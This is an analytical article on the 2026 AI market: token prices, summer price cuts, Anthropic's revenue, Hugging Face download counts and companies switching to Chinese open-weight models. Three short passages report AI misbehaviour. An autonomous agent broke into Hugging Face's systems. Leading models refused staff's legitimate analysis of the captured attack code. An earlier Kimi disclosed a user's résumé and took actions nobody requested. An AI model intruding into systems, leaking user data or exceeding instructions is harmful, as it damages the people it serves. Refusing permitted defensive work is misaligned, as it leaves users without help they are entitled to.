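So a customer who moved this work from GPT-5.6 Sol to Kimi K3 would save 29 percent, not half, and would wait about twice as long for each token. Grok 4.5, a closed model from the American company xAI, costs more per token than Zhipu's GLM-5.2 but less to run on the whole suite. The cost of running a benchmark suite is a better guide to spending than the price list, although the suite isn't anyone's workload and wrong answers are billed the same as right ones.

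Tokens aren't a fixed unit either. *限时打折引流，Anthropic发布变相涨价版中端模型* (吕, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 splits text differently from earlier versions, so the same passage can take up to 1.35 times as many tokens. At that maximum, a price of $2 per million tokens is equivalent to $2.70 on the old count.

DeepSeek R1 undercut OpenAI's reasoning model by a factor of 27, but Kimi K3 offered only a moderate discount on near-frontier work. Customers who mainly wanted cheap tokens had better options, including one closed American model.

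### Cheaper models that most buyers passed over

Even a large discount doesn't necessarily win customers. Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, tracked prices and usage on OpenRouter from May to September 2025. Closed models cost several times as much as open ones, yet they processed about 80 percent of the tokens and earned about 96 percent of the revenue. On GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions, the open models' average score, weighted by usage, was about 90 percent of the closed models'.

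The size of the price gap depends on which average is used. Nagle and Yue report that open models cost 15.66 percent of what closed models cost, which makes closed models about 6.4 times as expensive. They also give average summer prices of $1.86 for closed models and $0.23 for open ones per million tokens, a ratio of about eight. Both calculations weight models by use, but they are separate averages and needn't agree. Eastwood mixes the two in an article from MIT's business school, *AI open models have benefits. So why aren't they more widely used?*, by describing $1.86 and $0.23 as a sixfold gap, and Taboga repeats this. Eastwood also writes in one place that closed models cost 87 percent more, when the finding is that open models cost 87 percent less.

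Nagle and Yue then looked for closed models that a better and cheaper open model could have replaced. Alibaba's Qwen 235B, for example, scored 75 percent on GPQA, while OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored 67 percent. Qwen also did better on a coding test and cost $0.18 per million tokens, compared with $2.00 for GPT-4.1, yet GPT-4.1 was used far more. For each week from June to August, they found every such closed model and calculated what its users would have saved by moving all their work to the open alternative. The savings were between 57 and 80 percent of all spending on OpenRouter, depending on the benchmark and on how they chose among several suitable open models. They applied the median, 70.6 percent, to an estimated world market of $35.1 billion, which gave a potential saving of $24.8 billion for 2025.

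That is a long extrapolation from a platform with about 1 percent of the market. With other estimates of the market's size, the result ranges from $20.1 billion to $48.3 billion. The calculation also leaves out the cost of switching and assumes that closed models' prices stay the same. If customers had started leaving on that scale, the leaders would probably have cut prices, and many customers could have saved money by staying.

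The $25 billion is best understood as what customers paid for qualities that benchmarks miss, plus what they spent out of habit or ignorance. Nagle and Yue suggest reasons of both kinds. A company may want a supplier it can sue, or it may have tuned its prompts to one model's quirks. It may also not know that a better model came out last month, or may wrongly believe that running an open model exposes its data. Their study can't separate these reasons, but it found that open models were used 63 to 88 percent less than closed models with the same price and benchmark scores, so factors other than price and scores must have a large effect.

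The reverse calculation gives a much smaller number. Without open models, their users would have had to buy closed ones of at least equal quality, at an extra cost of $350 million to $1.23 billion in 2025. That direct saving was small next to the leaders' revenue, though it excludes any pressure that open models put on closed models' prices.

By July 2026, the share of OpenRouter tokens processed by closed models from the four largest American developers had fallen to 23 percent, though the number they processed had nearly tripled since January. Spending has shifted less than token use. Liu (2026), in *China's AI catch-up is forcing Silicon Valley to cut prices*, reported in August that Chinese models had the largest share of spending in only seven of OpenRouter's nearly thirty task categories. A developer can lose most of a market by volume and still keep much of its revenue if the work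 it loses is low-priced.

### The price cuts of summer 2026

In Nagle and Yue's data, prices within each family of models hardly changed. A year later, the leaders changed theirs several times in two months. In June OpenAI announced three sizes of GPT-5.6, called Sol, Terra and Luna, and their prices (Willison, 2026). On 30 July, three days after Moonshot released Kimi K3's weights, OpenAI cut the prices of the two smaller models. On 10 August Anthropic dropped a planned price increase for Claude Sonnet 5, its mid-range model (杨, *取消涨价50%计划！Anthropic永久锁定Sonnet 5低价，AI代理成本趋稳*). In September OpenAI replaced Sol and Luna with cheaper successors, which Franzen (2026) described in *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models, slashing API costs* as workhorses for common business tasks.

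| Date | Change | Old or planned price, input / output | New price, input / output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 July | GPT-5.6 Luna | $1 / $6 | $0.20 / $1.20 |
| 30 July | GPT-5.6 Terra | $2.50 / $15 | $2 / $12 |
| 10 August | Claude Sonnet 5 | $3 / $15 from September | $2 / $10 |
| 22 September | GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Sol | $5 / $30 | $2 / $10 |
| 22 September | GPT-5.6 Luna to GPT-6 Luna | $0.20 / $1.20 | $0.10 / $0.50 |

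Liu's title attributes the cuts to Chinese competition, and some evidence supports that. Zhang and colleagues found that developers rarely change a model's price after release, whereas OpenAI changed these prices after three weeks. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) names cheap Chinese open-weight models as a source of pressure on OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI also made its deepest cut to Luna, which it sells for high-volume routine work, where open-weight models compete best.

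OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) gives a different reason for the price cuts and doesn't mention China. OpenAI says it had made its models cheaper to run, partly by having Sol rewrite the low-level software that runs on its chips. That work helped cut serving costs by 20 percent, and other experiments raised the efficiency of token generation by more than 15 percent. If both gains applied in full to every model, they would lower the cost of a token by about 30 percent, enough to cover the 20 percent price cut to Terra but not the 80 percent cut to Luna. The rest must have come from savings OpenAI didn't quantify or from Luna's profit margin.

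OpenAI's choice of which models to make cheaper is also evidence against Kimi K3 as the main cause of the price cuts. GPT-5.6 Sol was the OpenAI model closest to Kimi K3 in capability, and its price didn't change in July. Luna's new output price was about a quarter of what Zhipu charged for GLM-5.2, far lower than OpenAI needed to match that competitor.

OpenAI's American rivals were also cutting prices. 凤凰网's *OpenAI大幅降低两款GPT-5.6模型价格* (2026), relaying a CNBC report, describes customers who had let their staff use AI freely and were now trying to control their spending. Shortly after the Kimi K3 announcement, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5, which it said roughly matched its flagship Fable 5 on coding and office work at half the price. Microsoft was also promoting its own cheap models. Google said that Gemini 3.6 Flash cost less per task than Kimi K3 and other Chinese models. Google's choice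 of comparison suggests that Chinese prices may have affected OpenAI indirectly, through American competitors trying to beat them.

Anthropic's decision is even harder to attribute to China. On 30 June, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Sonnet 5* (2026) announced both the low introductory price and the later increase, when GLM-5.2 was already on sale for less than half as much. Kimi K3 came out afterwards, but at $3 and $15 it cost the same as Anthropic planned to charge from September. OpenAI's price cut for Terra changed the comparison more. Sonnet 5 would have been more expensive than Terra at $3 and $15, but was slightly cheaper or level at $2 and $10. 杨 points to Anthropic's coming share sale and to customers' wish for predictable costs. All of these could have played a part.

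Chinese competition probably helped lower prices for routine work, where buyers had the most alternatives. But prices might well have fallen without it, because the American companies were also competing with one another.

Whether the cuts reduced revenue depends on how much more customers then used the models. After an 80 percent cut, use has to grow fivefold for revenue to stay the same. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter traffic, found that models priced 10 percent lower were used only 0.5 to 0.7 percent more. If customers responded to a price cut in that way, Luna's use would rise by roughly 10 percent and its revenue would fall by more than three quarters. However, the study compared different models, and the expensive ones are often better. It did not measure how use changes when the same model's price falls by 80 percent.

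OpenAI's *Building abundant intelligence* predicts that cheaper models will make more tasks worth automating, and that wider use will bring in more revenue to pay for better models. But OpenAI gets no extra revenue from a customer who was already summarising every contract and now pays less for the same summaries.

### Revenue and investment

Anthropic published revenue figures covering the months after Kimi K3 while it was preparing to sell shares to the public. *Ahead of IPO, Anthropic reveals its revenue grew 45% sequentially to $16.8B* (Wheatley, 2026) reports revenue of $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 45 percent more than in the second. The financial news site 24/7 Wall St. (2026), relaying a post on X, puts third-quarter revenue at a little more than twelve times that of a year earlier.

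The two growth rates imply revenue of about $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 and $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026. Revenue therefore roughly doubled each quarter, on average, before growth slowed to 45 percent in the quarter when Kimi K3 came out. In dollars, growth rose from an average of $3.4 billion a quarter to $5.2 billion. Doubling every quarter can't last long, so the slower percentage growth is poor evidence of damage from Chinese models. The American government also barred access to Anthropic's two strongest models from mid-June until the start of July, as 吕 reported. The ban may have held down second-quarter revenue and made third-quarter growth look better.

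The monthly figures show no slump either. A company's run rate is its recent revenue scaled up to a full year. Anthropic's was above $47 billion in early May and about $81 billion on 31 October. 钛媒体's *Anthropic：截至今年10月底，年化营收约为810亿美元* (2026) reports that it rose by $10 billion in October. That is growth of 14 percent, compared with an average of about 9 percent a month from May to September. The number of customers paying more than $100,000 a year had reached 11,900. *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion* (Ehsan, 2026) notes a warning in Anthropic's filing that growth may slow sharply. Companies selling shares routinely list such risks, so the warning doesn't show that a slowdown had begun.

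Profit is less clear. *Anthropic tells investors Q3 revenue reached $16.8bn, FT reports* (Dina, 2026) describes Anthropic as profitable on an adjusted basis in the third quarter, while 24/7 Wall St. puts its operating loss at $567 million, or 3.4 percent of revenue. Both can be true, because companies leave some costs out of adjusted profit. A price war would first squeeze the margin on serving a model, which neither figure measures. An operating loss also includes the costs of research and training, so a company can earn a good margin on every answer and still lose money building the next model.

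The OpenAI figures that Nagle and Yue used are more than a year old, so they can't show any effect of Kimi K3. By those figures, the company's revenue run rate was $12 billion in July 2025, with about a fifth coming from the API. If most revenue still comes from subscriptions, a cut in API prices directly affects only a minor part of the business.

None of this shows what Anthropic would have earned without open-weight competition. Its accounts don't record customers who tried GLM-5.2 and never signed a contract with Anthropic. Li Jianian, an entrepreneur in Los Angeles whom Liu interviewed, found GLM-5.2 as good as Claude for about 70 percent of daily work and moved some coding tasks to it. Anthropic may well have lost a lot of business like this and gained several times as much new business. But the stronger claim, that releases such as Kimi K3 have already reduced the leaders' revenue,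 doesn't fit Anthropic's accounts.

Investment hasn't obviously suffered either. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic had $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing and related infrastructure. Some of its financing predates Kimi K3, including $65 billion raised from investors in May, so the total doesn't measure investors' response to the release.

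The commitments do make a later price war more dangerous. Anthropic expects to incur $451.6 billion of them by the end of 2030, an average of more than $100 billion a year, which is above its current run rate. A company with few fixed costs can shrink when prices fall, but Anthropic needs its revenue to keep growing to pay for computing it has already ordered.

### What keeps customers with the leaders

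ChatGPT and Codex subscribers are buying a product that includes more than a model. When OpenAI cut Luna's API price by 80 percent, it kept its subscription prices the same but let subscribers do more with Luna and Terra before using up their allowance.

Taboga breaks such a product into parts. The model sits inside a harness, software that writes the prompts, calls the model repeatedly, and handles failures. Claude Code and Codex, the leaders' coding assistants, are harnesses. The product also needs tools such as a web browser, a search system for current information, and enough chips to answer quickly. Somebody also has to promise that the service will stay up and that the customer's data will be safe. A follower that publishes its weights gives away only the model, and the customer has to build or buy the rest.

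Switching gets harder as customers build around a product. A company that uses Claude Code may have connected it to its code archive, decided which files the tool can change, and written tests that suit how Claude behaves. To change models, the company has to recheck all of this. A person who has used ChatGPT for years would leave behind old conversations and whatever the service had saved from them.

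These costs are mostly paid once, while the saving from a cheaper model comes every month, so large users have the most reason to switch. The start-up Lindy reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek to save several million dollars. Taboga also cites one developer's estimate that an hour of AI-assisted coding cost about $10 with a leading American model and less than 50 cents with DeepSeek. At 1,000 hours a month, switching would save at least $9,500, which would soon pay for a week of an engineer's time. Someone who codes for five hours a month would save less than $50 and might not switch.

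Banks, hospitals and public offices may have to show where their data is stored, let auditors inspect the system and name a company that accepts liability when something goes wrong. A downloaded model comes with none of this. Chinese law also obliges companies to cooperate with the state's intelligence services, which matters to a customer who sends data to a Chinese developer's API but not to one who runs the weights in-house. Yet Nagle and Yue met organizations that feared foreign agents could intercept their questions even when the model ran locally. Part of the leaders' advantage therefore rests on a misunderstanding and could disappear if buyers were better informed.

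Reliability is a more solid advantage for the American models. Moonshot had to stop taking new subscribers because it lacked capacity, and Kimi K3 was the slowest of the six models in Taboga's comparison. Moonshot acknowledged that the model can make decisions the user didn't ask for when instructions are ambiguous. An earlier version of Kimi once disclosed a user's résumé to a stranger. American models make mistakes too, but a customer who has already tested one knows roughly what to expect.

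Small differences in reliability matter more in long tasks. Taboga uses a simple formula to explain why a model that has learned by imitating a stronger one may do well on short tests and worse on long jobs. If it has a probability ε of going wrong at each step, and the steps are independent, the chance of at least one error in T steps is

1 − (1 − ε)ᵀ

If a model has a 0.1 percent chance of making a mistake at each step, its chance of making at least one is about 10 percent over 100 steps and 63 percent over 1,000. A model trained by trial and error on the whole task can learn to recover from its mistakes, but one trained only to copy good answers has seen few mistakes to recover from. This argument applies to followers only to the extent that they rely on distillation, and many also train by trial and error. It is still unclear how much of a leader's advantage distillation can copy.

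Other companies can offer some of these protections too. A hosting provider can run an open-weight model on American servers, guarantee its availability and accept liability in a contract, and several companies sell coding assistants that work with any model. A bank that would never download Kimi K3 might rent it from a cloud company it already uses. The cloud company would then have the advantages of trust and convenience, and it has little reason to care whose model the customer picks.

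## How far the models have spread and who builds on them

Developers of open-weight models can't count their users the way developers of closed models can count customers, because anyone may copy the files and run them in private. Estimates of how far these models have spread therefore rely on public activity, such as downloads from Hugging Face, derivatives published there, and requests sent through marketplaces like OpenRouter. By early 2026, Chinese models were ahead of other open-weight models on all of these measures. It is harder to tell how much of this use would otherwise have gone to the leaders.

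### What the counts leave out

Lambert and Brand (2026), in *The ATOM Report*, tracked about 1,500 language models on Hugging Face from November 2023 to March 2026. The site counts a download whenever a person or a program requests a model's files. If a software company's automatic tests fetch a small model 50 times a day, they add more than 18,000 downloads a year, even if no customer ever uses the model. A bank that downloads a large model once and serves it to 20,000 employees adds one. So the count tends to overstate the use of small models that programmers run in tests and understate the use of large models that serve many people. It also misses use of the copies that cloud companies keep and downloads from other sites, such as China's ModelScope.

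Lambert and Brand removed suspicious spikes only from the data up to July 2025, and most of the Chinese lead built up after that. They still trust the trend because the other usage data they examined moved the same way. They assigned each model to the country where its developer has its headquarters, so their totals measure where models come from, not where people use them.

Lambert and Brand counted a derivative if its maker had uploaded it to Hugging Face and tagged the model it came from, and if it had more than five downloads. They left out files that only repackage a model to run on ordinary computers. The count therefore misses private derivatives, such as a version of Qwen that a hospital fine-tunes on its discharge letters, and may include a student's abandoned experiment. A March review by Hugging Face (2026) found that about half of all models on the site had fewer than 200 downloads.

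OpenRouter counts the tokens that models process, which is closer to real use. But it has no record of requests sent directly to OpenAI, through a cloud company, or to a model on the user's own machines. Lambert and Brand also received data for only the ten most-used open models each month, so a developer whose traffic is spread over many models can be missing from their figures even though people still use its models.

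### Qwen's lead

Chinese models passed American ones in total downloads in late July 2025. Lambert and Brand counted 1.15 billion downloads of Chinese models by March 2026, compared with 723 million of American ones and 163 million of European ones. A year earlier, American models had led Chinese ones by 177 million to 97 million.

Alibaba's Qwen family accounted for 942 million of the downloads of Chinese models. The other Chinese developers' models together had about 208 million, less than half of the 476 million for Meta's Llama. China's lead in downloads is therefore due to Alibaba alone, and we can infer little from it about Moonshot or Zhipu, whose models compete more directly with the leaders' best.

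China's share of downloads also depends on which models one counts. It was 56 percent of the downloads that Lambert and Brand tracked, but Hugging Face put it at 41 percent of all downloads on the site over the past year. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) used the site's complete weekly download history from June 2020 to August 2025. According to The Decoder's *China wins the open model race*, the paper found that China had 44 percent of downloads made within a year of a model's creation, the United States 28 percent and individual users 14 percent. Groups that compress models or package them for people who aren't programmers accounted for more than a fifth of downloads. Someone who gets Qwen from such a group may therefore not be counted as a user of a Chinese model.

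Most downloads are of small models. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters accounted for about three quarters of downloads in Lambert and Brand's data. In February 2026, six small Qwen3 models had 32.9 million downloads, slightly more than everything published by Zhipu, MiniMax, Mistral, Moonshot, Nvidia and OpenAI combined.

The pattern is even stronger across the whole site, which also hosts models that search or sort text instead of writing it. According to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), a summary of Hugging Face's August report, models with fewer than a billion parameters account for 83 percent of all-time downloads and models above 100 billion for only 1 percent. One tiny model from 2022 or earlier, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, helps software find sentences with similar meanings. People and programs downloaded it 1.55 billion times in seven months, more than Lambert and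 Brand counted for all Chinese language models combined in over two years.

A small Qwen model can run on a laptop and tag documents, but it can't do the long coding jobs that companies pay Anthropic for. Many of its users would never have bought a leading closed model for the same task, so a download is weak evidence of lost revenue, especially when the model is small.

Derivatives show more commitment because someone has spent time adapting the model. Qwen was the base of 1 percent of new derivatives in January 2024 and 69 percent in February 2026. Llama's share fell from a peak of 44 percent in August 2024 to 11 percent. But Alibaba released Qwen3.5 in February 2026, and Lambert and Brand describe Qwen's usual share since May 2025 as 40 percent or more, so the 69 percent is better read as unusually high.

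### American models that people do use

Because small models get so many more downloads, Lambert and Brand also compare each model with others of its own size and age. They call the result the Relative Adoption Metric:

RAM = D ÷ C₁₀

Here D is a model's download count a given number of days after release, and C₁₀ is the tenth-highest count among models in the same size class at the same age. Qwen3.5-4B, for example, had 2.4 million downloads after 30 days. The tenth-highest count in its class was 500,000, so it scored 4.8.

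| Model | Developer's country | Size class, parameters | Days after release | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | United States | 100–250 billion | 180 | 20.3 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | United States | 100–250 billion | 60 | 11.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | China | 100–250 billion | 60 | 6.7 |
| MiniMax M2.1 | China | 100–250 billion | 90 | 0.8 |
| Kimi K2.5 | China | over 250 billion | 90 | 9.6 |
| GLM-5 | China | over 250 billion | 90 | 7.4 |

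OpenAI's gpt-oss and Nvidia's Nemotron do very well on this measure, but their size class is easy to lead. By May 2026 gpt-oss-120b had 37.8 million downloads and the next model in the class had 6.1 million. Four of the ten most-downloaded models in the class were older ones from the French company Mistral. The metric corrects for a model's size but not for the strength of its competition, so scores from different classes don't show which model more people chose.

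Raw download totals support the same conclusion about gpt-oss, though. From July 2025 to March 2026, OpenAI's few open models had 79 million downloads, two thirds as many as DeepSeek's. The smaller gpt-oss-20b led its size class. Nvidia was far behind with 31 million since August 2025, while the research institute Ai2 had 15 million and IBM had 9 million.

Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models* took the strength of gpt-oss as a sign that America could have the smartest open models again in 2026, even if fewer people used them. At the start of December the best open-weight model was still Chinese. But developers evidently don't avoid American models when a good one comes in a convenient size. If the Chinese lead comes mainly from publishing more and better models, American companies could reduce it by doing the same.

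### Three billion downloads, or two

In August 2026 Alibaba announced that Qwen had more than 3 billion downloads and 300,000 derivatives. Hugging Face published lower figures the same week. Both sets of figures can be right because they cover different periods and platforms.

| Figure for Qwen | What it covers | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Lambert and Brand's downloads | Selected language models on Hugging Face, November 2023 to March 2026 | 942 million |
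| Hugging Face's August downloads | Hugging Face, 2026 only | 2.045 billion |
| Alibaba's downloads | All platforms | over 3 billion |
| Hugging Face's March derivatives | Qwen family | over 113,000 |
| Hugging Face's March derivatives, wider count | Every model tagged Qwen | over 200,000 |
| Hugging Face's August derivatives | Hugging Face | 151,448 |
| Alibaba's derivatives | Alibaba's own count | over 300,000 |

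Rai (2026) wrote in *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* that Alibaba's 3 billion downloads came in the previous six months. *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (2026), a China Daily article republished by the Chinese trade body CCPIT, describes the figure as a cumulative total across all platforms, including ModelScope. The cumulative reading fits the other data better. Lambert and Brand's figures imply roughly 600 to 700 million Qwen downloads before 2026. Adding the 2.045 billion from 2026 brings Hugging Face's total to about 2.7 billion, which leaves a few hundred million for other sites.

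The gap in derivatives probably comes from how loosely one counts them. In March the wider count was about 1.8 times the narrower one. If the same ratio held in August, the narrow count of 151,448 would correspond to a wide count of roughly 270,000, and models on other platforms could account for the rest.

Qwen is far ahead in both downloads and derivative models. Hugging Face recorded 418 million downloads for Google's models in 2026 and 227 million for Meta's. According to the August report, as quoted by Constellation Research, Google's models have 82,506 derivatives and Qwen has 2.6 times as many as Meta. The number of Qwen derivatives grew by 180 to 210 a day throughout the first seven months of the year, so the growth didn't depend on a single popular launch.

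Many of these derivatives add little to the model. The AI Wire reports 28,531 conversions of Qwen to GGUF, a file format that helps models run on ordinary computers. Alibaba's team made only 54 of them. These conversions spread Qwen to people without expensive chips at almost no cost to Alibaba, but they shouldn't be counted as new products.

### Tokens on a small marketplace

Taboga's estimates from OpenRouter data show that developers there quickly moved away from the leaders. The table compares closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI with all other models, in trillions of tokens a week.

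| Week beginning | Four American developers' closed models | Everything else | Four developers' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 January 2025 | 0.34 | 0.19 | 64% |
| 19 January 2026 | 4.61 | 2.88 | 62% |
| 20 July 2026 | 13.19 | 44.81 | 23% |

As Taboga points out, the four developers' closed models processed about 39 times as many tokens in July 2026 as in January 2025, even though their share fell. Their share hardly changed in the first year, which included the releases of DeepSeek R1, Qwen3 and Kimi K2. Nearly all of the fall came in the first half of 2026, and it ended before Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights on 27 July.

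"Everything else" includes the four developers' own open models, such as gpt-oss, and closed models from smaller companies, so it is broader than Chinese or open-weight models. But other figures show that Chinese models took a good part of the growth. Human Progress quotes a July CNBC report that American companies on OpenRouter had sent more than 30 percent of their tokens to Chinese models every week since 8 February, with a peak of 46 percent.

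OpenRouter is a poor sample of the whole market. It accounted for only about 1 percent of the market in Nagle and Yue's 2025 study, and it mainly attracts customers who want to change models easily. A company that wants only Claude can buy it from Anthropic or a cloud provider, and OpenRouter's data doesn't include use through ChatGPT subscriptions. Counting tokens also gives heavy weight to agents, which may read the same code many times during one job. A few companies running agents on a cheap model could use more tokens than thousands of people asking questions.

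Older figures for the same platform still circulate as if they were current. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* cites Mozilla's 2026 report for the claim that open models account for 20 percent of token use and 4 percent of revenue. Nagle and Yue found those same shares in the summer of 2025, so the figures probably predate most of the shift.

Company spending looks very different. *Chinese open-source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (Nolan, 2026) reports data from Ramp, which handles companies' card payments and expenses. In July 2026, 6.1 percent of Ramp's customers that bought AI paid a platform that serves open and Chinese models, up from 4.5 percent in January. That month, 43.5 percent paid Anthropic and 39.7 percent paid OpenAI, and both shares had risen since June. Ara Kharazian, Ramp's economist, saw no reduction yet in spending on either company.

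Ramp counts every company that pays, however little. It would probably miss a company that rents Qwen through its ordinary cloud account or runs it on its own machines. Its figures and OpenRouter's are compatible if a minority of companies, mainly ones with their own engineers, have moved a great deal of routine work to Chinese models while most still buy from the American leaders. Many may use both. Fable 5, Anthropic's most expensive model at the time, accounted for only 6 percent of the tokens Ramp's customers bought from Anthropic, which suggests that much of their work didn't need the best model.

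### Companies that moved work

The clearest example of a switch is Lindy, a 25-person start-up that moved from Claude to DeepSeek in June 2026. Its chief executive, Flo Crivello, said that Anthropic had been the company's largest expense, larger than payroll, and that DeepSeek cost a tenth as much (Michigan Public, *American AI is expensive. Some startups are turning to cheap Chinese models*, 2026). The Decoder reports that an American company hosts the model in the United States. Anthropic therefore lost a customer to an American host, and DeepSeek may have earned nothing from the switch.

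Larger companies are more cautious. On 17 July Fortune (2026) reported that Airbnb and Siemens were experimenting with models from Alibaba and DeepSeek to save money. DoorDash co-founder Andy Fang described a Moonshot model as better and cheaper. On 27 July Fortune (2026) reported that the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase said it was switching to Chinese models to cut costs. LaunchLemonade, which runs AI agents for regulated industries, uses both Chinese and American models. Quartz (2026) reports that Zhipu's GLM-5.2 had joined Claude and ChatGPT among the company's five most-used models.

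Thomson Reuters, which sells legal and business information, built a specialized model, Thomson-1, from Snowdon, its own adaptation of Alibaba's Qwen. It used Thomson-1 for document review that had previously run on Claude. Joel Hron, the company's chief technology officer, argued that specializing a strong open model can give good results for less money than buying ever-larger models. Thomson Reuters can do this more easily than most businesses because it has a great deal of legal material and staff who can judge the model's answers.

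These cases show that Chinese models can replace American ones in real work, but not how often they do. Companies like to announce savings, and they rarely announce that they tried a cheaper model and dropped it. Testing a model is also much easier than moving daily operations to it.

People often repeat a much larger figure, that 80 percent of American start-ups use Chinese models. It comes from Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. In August 2025 The Economist quoted him as saying of entrepreneurs pitching to the firm that there was an "80% chance they're using a Chinese open-source model." He later clarified that the figure applied only to start-ups using open models, perhaps 20 to 30 percent of the total, which works out to 16 to 24 percent of all start-ups. The estimate is one investor's impression of the companies that approach one firm, and it dates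 from well before the shift on OpenRouter.

### American products built on Chinese weights

Some companies use Chinese weights to make products that compete with the leaders' own. In March 2026 the coding company Cursor launched Composer 2, a model for its editor, which had more than a million daily users. Within hours a developer discovered that Cursor had built it on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, as Tunguz (2026) recounts. Moonshot publicly welcomed the product. Tunguz, who invests in start-ups, says Composer 2 comes close to the best closed models at one eighth of the price.

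Harvey sells AI software to law firms, and OpenAI is one of its investors. It used to customize closed models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. In August 2026 it announced Harvey Tenet, which it built by further training Kimi K3, a model whose weights Moonshot had released only the month before. Nolan reports that Tenet outperformed K3, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on complex legal tasks.

Besides a low price, open weights let Cursor and Harvey each train the model on its own work and keep control of the result. This also makes them less dependent on suppliers that sell rival products, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which have their own coding assistants. Alex Brunicki, a partner at the venture capital firm Backed VC, told Nolan that many companies were now fine-tuning open models on very specific data for one industry.

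Most of the new American open-weight models above 100 billion parameters in 2026 also build on Chinese ones, according to The AI Wire. A count by headquarters would treat these models as American, so Chinese training work may have spread further into American products than national totals show. Customers using an American application may not know which model it started from. Composer 2 would look entirely American if the developer hadn't noticed its Chinese base.

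### Three weeks without Fable 5

In the summer of 2026, customers gained another reason to want their own copies of model weights. On 12 June, the US Department of Commerce ordered Anthropic to stop offering Claude Fable 5 and the more powerful Mythos 5 to anyone outside the United States. The order also covered foreign nationals living in the country, including Anthropic's own employees (Gordon, 2026, *Anthropic’s Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI*). Anthropic then suspended both models for every customer. It restored access to Fable 5 on 1 July (*Fable’s Return and Fallout*).

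Paul Triolo, a partner at the advisory firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told Gordon that no government had previously ordered a developer to restrict a model by nationality. Triolo expected companies and governments to look at Chinese open-weight models, as well as at Mistral and the Canadian company Cohere. Zhipu released GLM-5.2 just after the order and advertised it as intelligence that nobody could suddenly withdraw. Zhipu's shares rose more than 30 percent in a day.

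Open weights on a customer's own machines would have kept working through all of this. A customer who rents an open-weight model from a hosting provider has less protection, because a government can give orders to the provider too. But that customer could take the same weights to a provider in another country, whereas only Anthropic and its partners could supply Fable 5. *Fable in Shackles*, a forum post about the episode, predicts that American companies in fields such as cybersecurity and biology will also want models they control, since Anthropic or the government might exclude them from the strongest ones. The post also predicts that many will still rely on hosting providers, because running a large model quickly is difficult.

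After an autonomous AI agent broke into Hugging Face's systems, the company's staff tried to analyse the captured attack code with leading closed models. The models refused because their safeguards flagged the legitimate request as a possible attack. The staff finished the analysis with a compressed copy of GLM-5.2 on the company's own machines, The AI Wire reports.

It is much less clear that the interruption led many customers to switch. Triolo and the other analysts Gordon quoted were making predictions within days of the order. Chinese models had already accounted for more than 30 percent of American companies' tokens on OpenRouter for four months. In July, after access returned, Anthropic gained more business customers in Ramp's data than any competitor. Ramp's data covers mainly American companies, though, and foreign customers had more reason to worry about a second order.

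Some of them turned to other suppliers. Japan suggested it might use OpenAI to strengthen its cyber defences, which would leave it just as exposed to an American order. In South Korea, Sung Kim, founder of the AI company Upstage, called for the country to become as self-reliant as possible.

### Governments and customers abroad

In 2025 South Korea's government chose LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Naver Cloud, NC AI and Upstage to develop competitive domestic models under its sovereign AI programme, which aims for models under national control. In February 2026 three Korean models were trending on Hugging Face at the same time. The country also has a data centre partnership with Reflection AI, an American start-up that plans to bring its own open-weight models there. Hugging Face's March review mentions similar national aims in Switzerland and in projects funded by the European Union.

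These programmes support open weights as a way of avoiding dependence, but they don't necessarily favour China. The cheapest way for a government to get a capable system in its own language may be to fine-tune a Chinese model on local data and run it on domestic machines. If it can afford to, it may prefer to train its own model or use one from a friendlier country. Chinese developers may then gain nothing beyond having set an example.

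The evidence for Southeast Asia and Africa is mainly about supply. Rai reports that Alibaba sells Qwen to companies in both regions through Alibaba Cloud, which gives it a reach that many rivals lack. Gordon says Chinese open models are popular in many developing countries because they offer a good balance of price and performance. Neither gives customer numbers or names a government that has chosen one of these models, and availability through a cloud service doesn't show that ministries or banks rely on them.

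The download totals don't fill this gap, because they sort models by the developer's country, not the user's. Hugging Face observes that people tend to use models most in the region where they were developed, partly because those models suit the local languages. A high global count therefore doesn't necessarily mean heavy use abroad. The best-documented foreign adopters are American companies, which are also the leaders' most important customers.

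### Whether use turns into dependence

People who download open weights can keep them. Of the 178 Chinese models with more than 20 billion parameters covered in the August report, 59 percent use the Apache 2.0 licence and 22 percent the MIT licence, according to China Daily. Neither Alibaba nor the Chinese government can therefore cut off people who have downloaded the weights the way the American government cut off foreign users of Fable 5.

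Some analysts expect a subtler dependence. Rai describes a cycle in which developers adopt a family of models and build derivatives, which attract more developers. In *State of Open Models in 2026*, theCUBE Research asks whether open models could become so embedded in companies' software, hardware and agents that they are hard to replace. Qwen is the most likely to reach that point, because it comes in many sizes and developers already use it by default. A company might have tests and fine-tuning code written for Qwen, and staff who are used to working with it.

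Llama had many of the same advantages and still lost its position. In January 2025 it processed 37.4 percent of the open-model tokens that Lambert and Brand tracked on OpenRouter. By August no Llama model was left in the monthly top ten, so its share was recorded as zero. DeepSeek's share fell from as much as 75.6 percent in June 2025 to 31.1 percent in January 2026, while Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash went from nothing to 27.2 percent within about a month of its release. Users who switched from DeepSeek to Xiaomi were still using a Chinese model, but neither company could count on keeping them.

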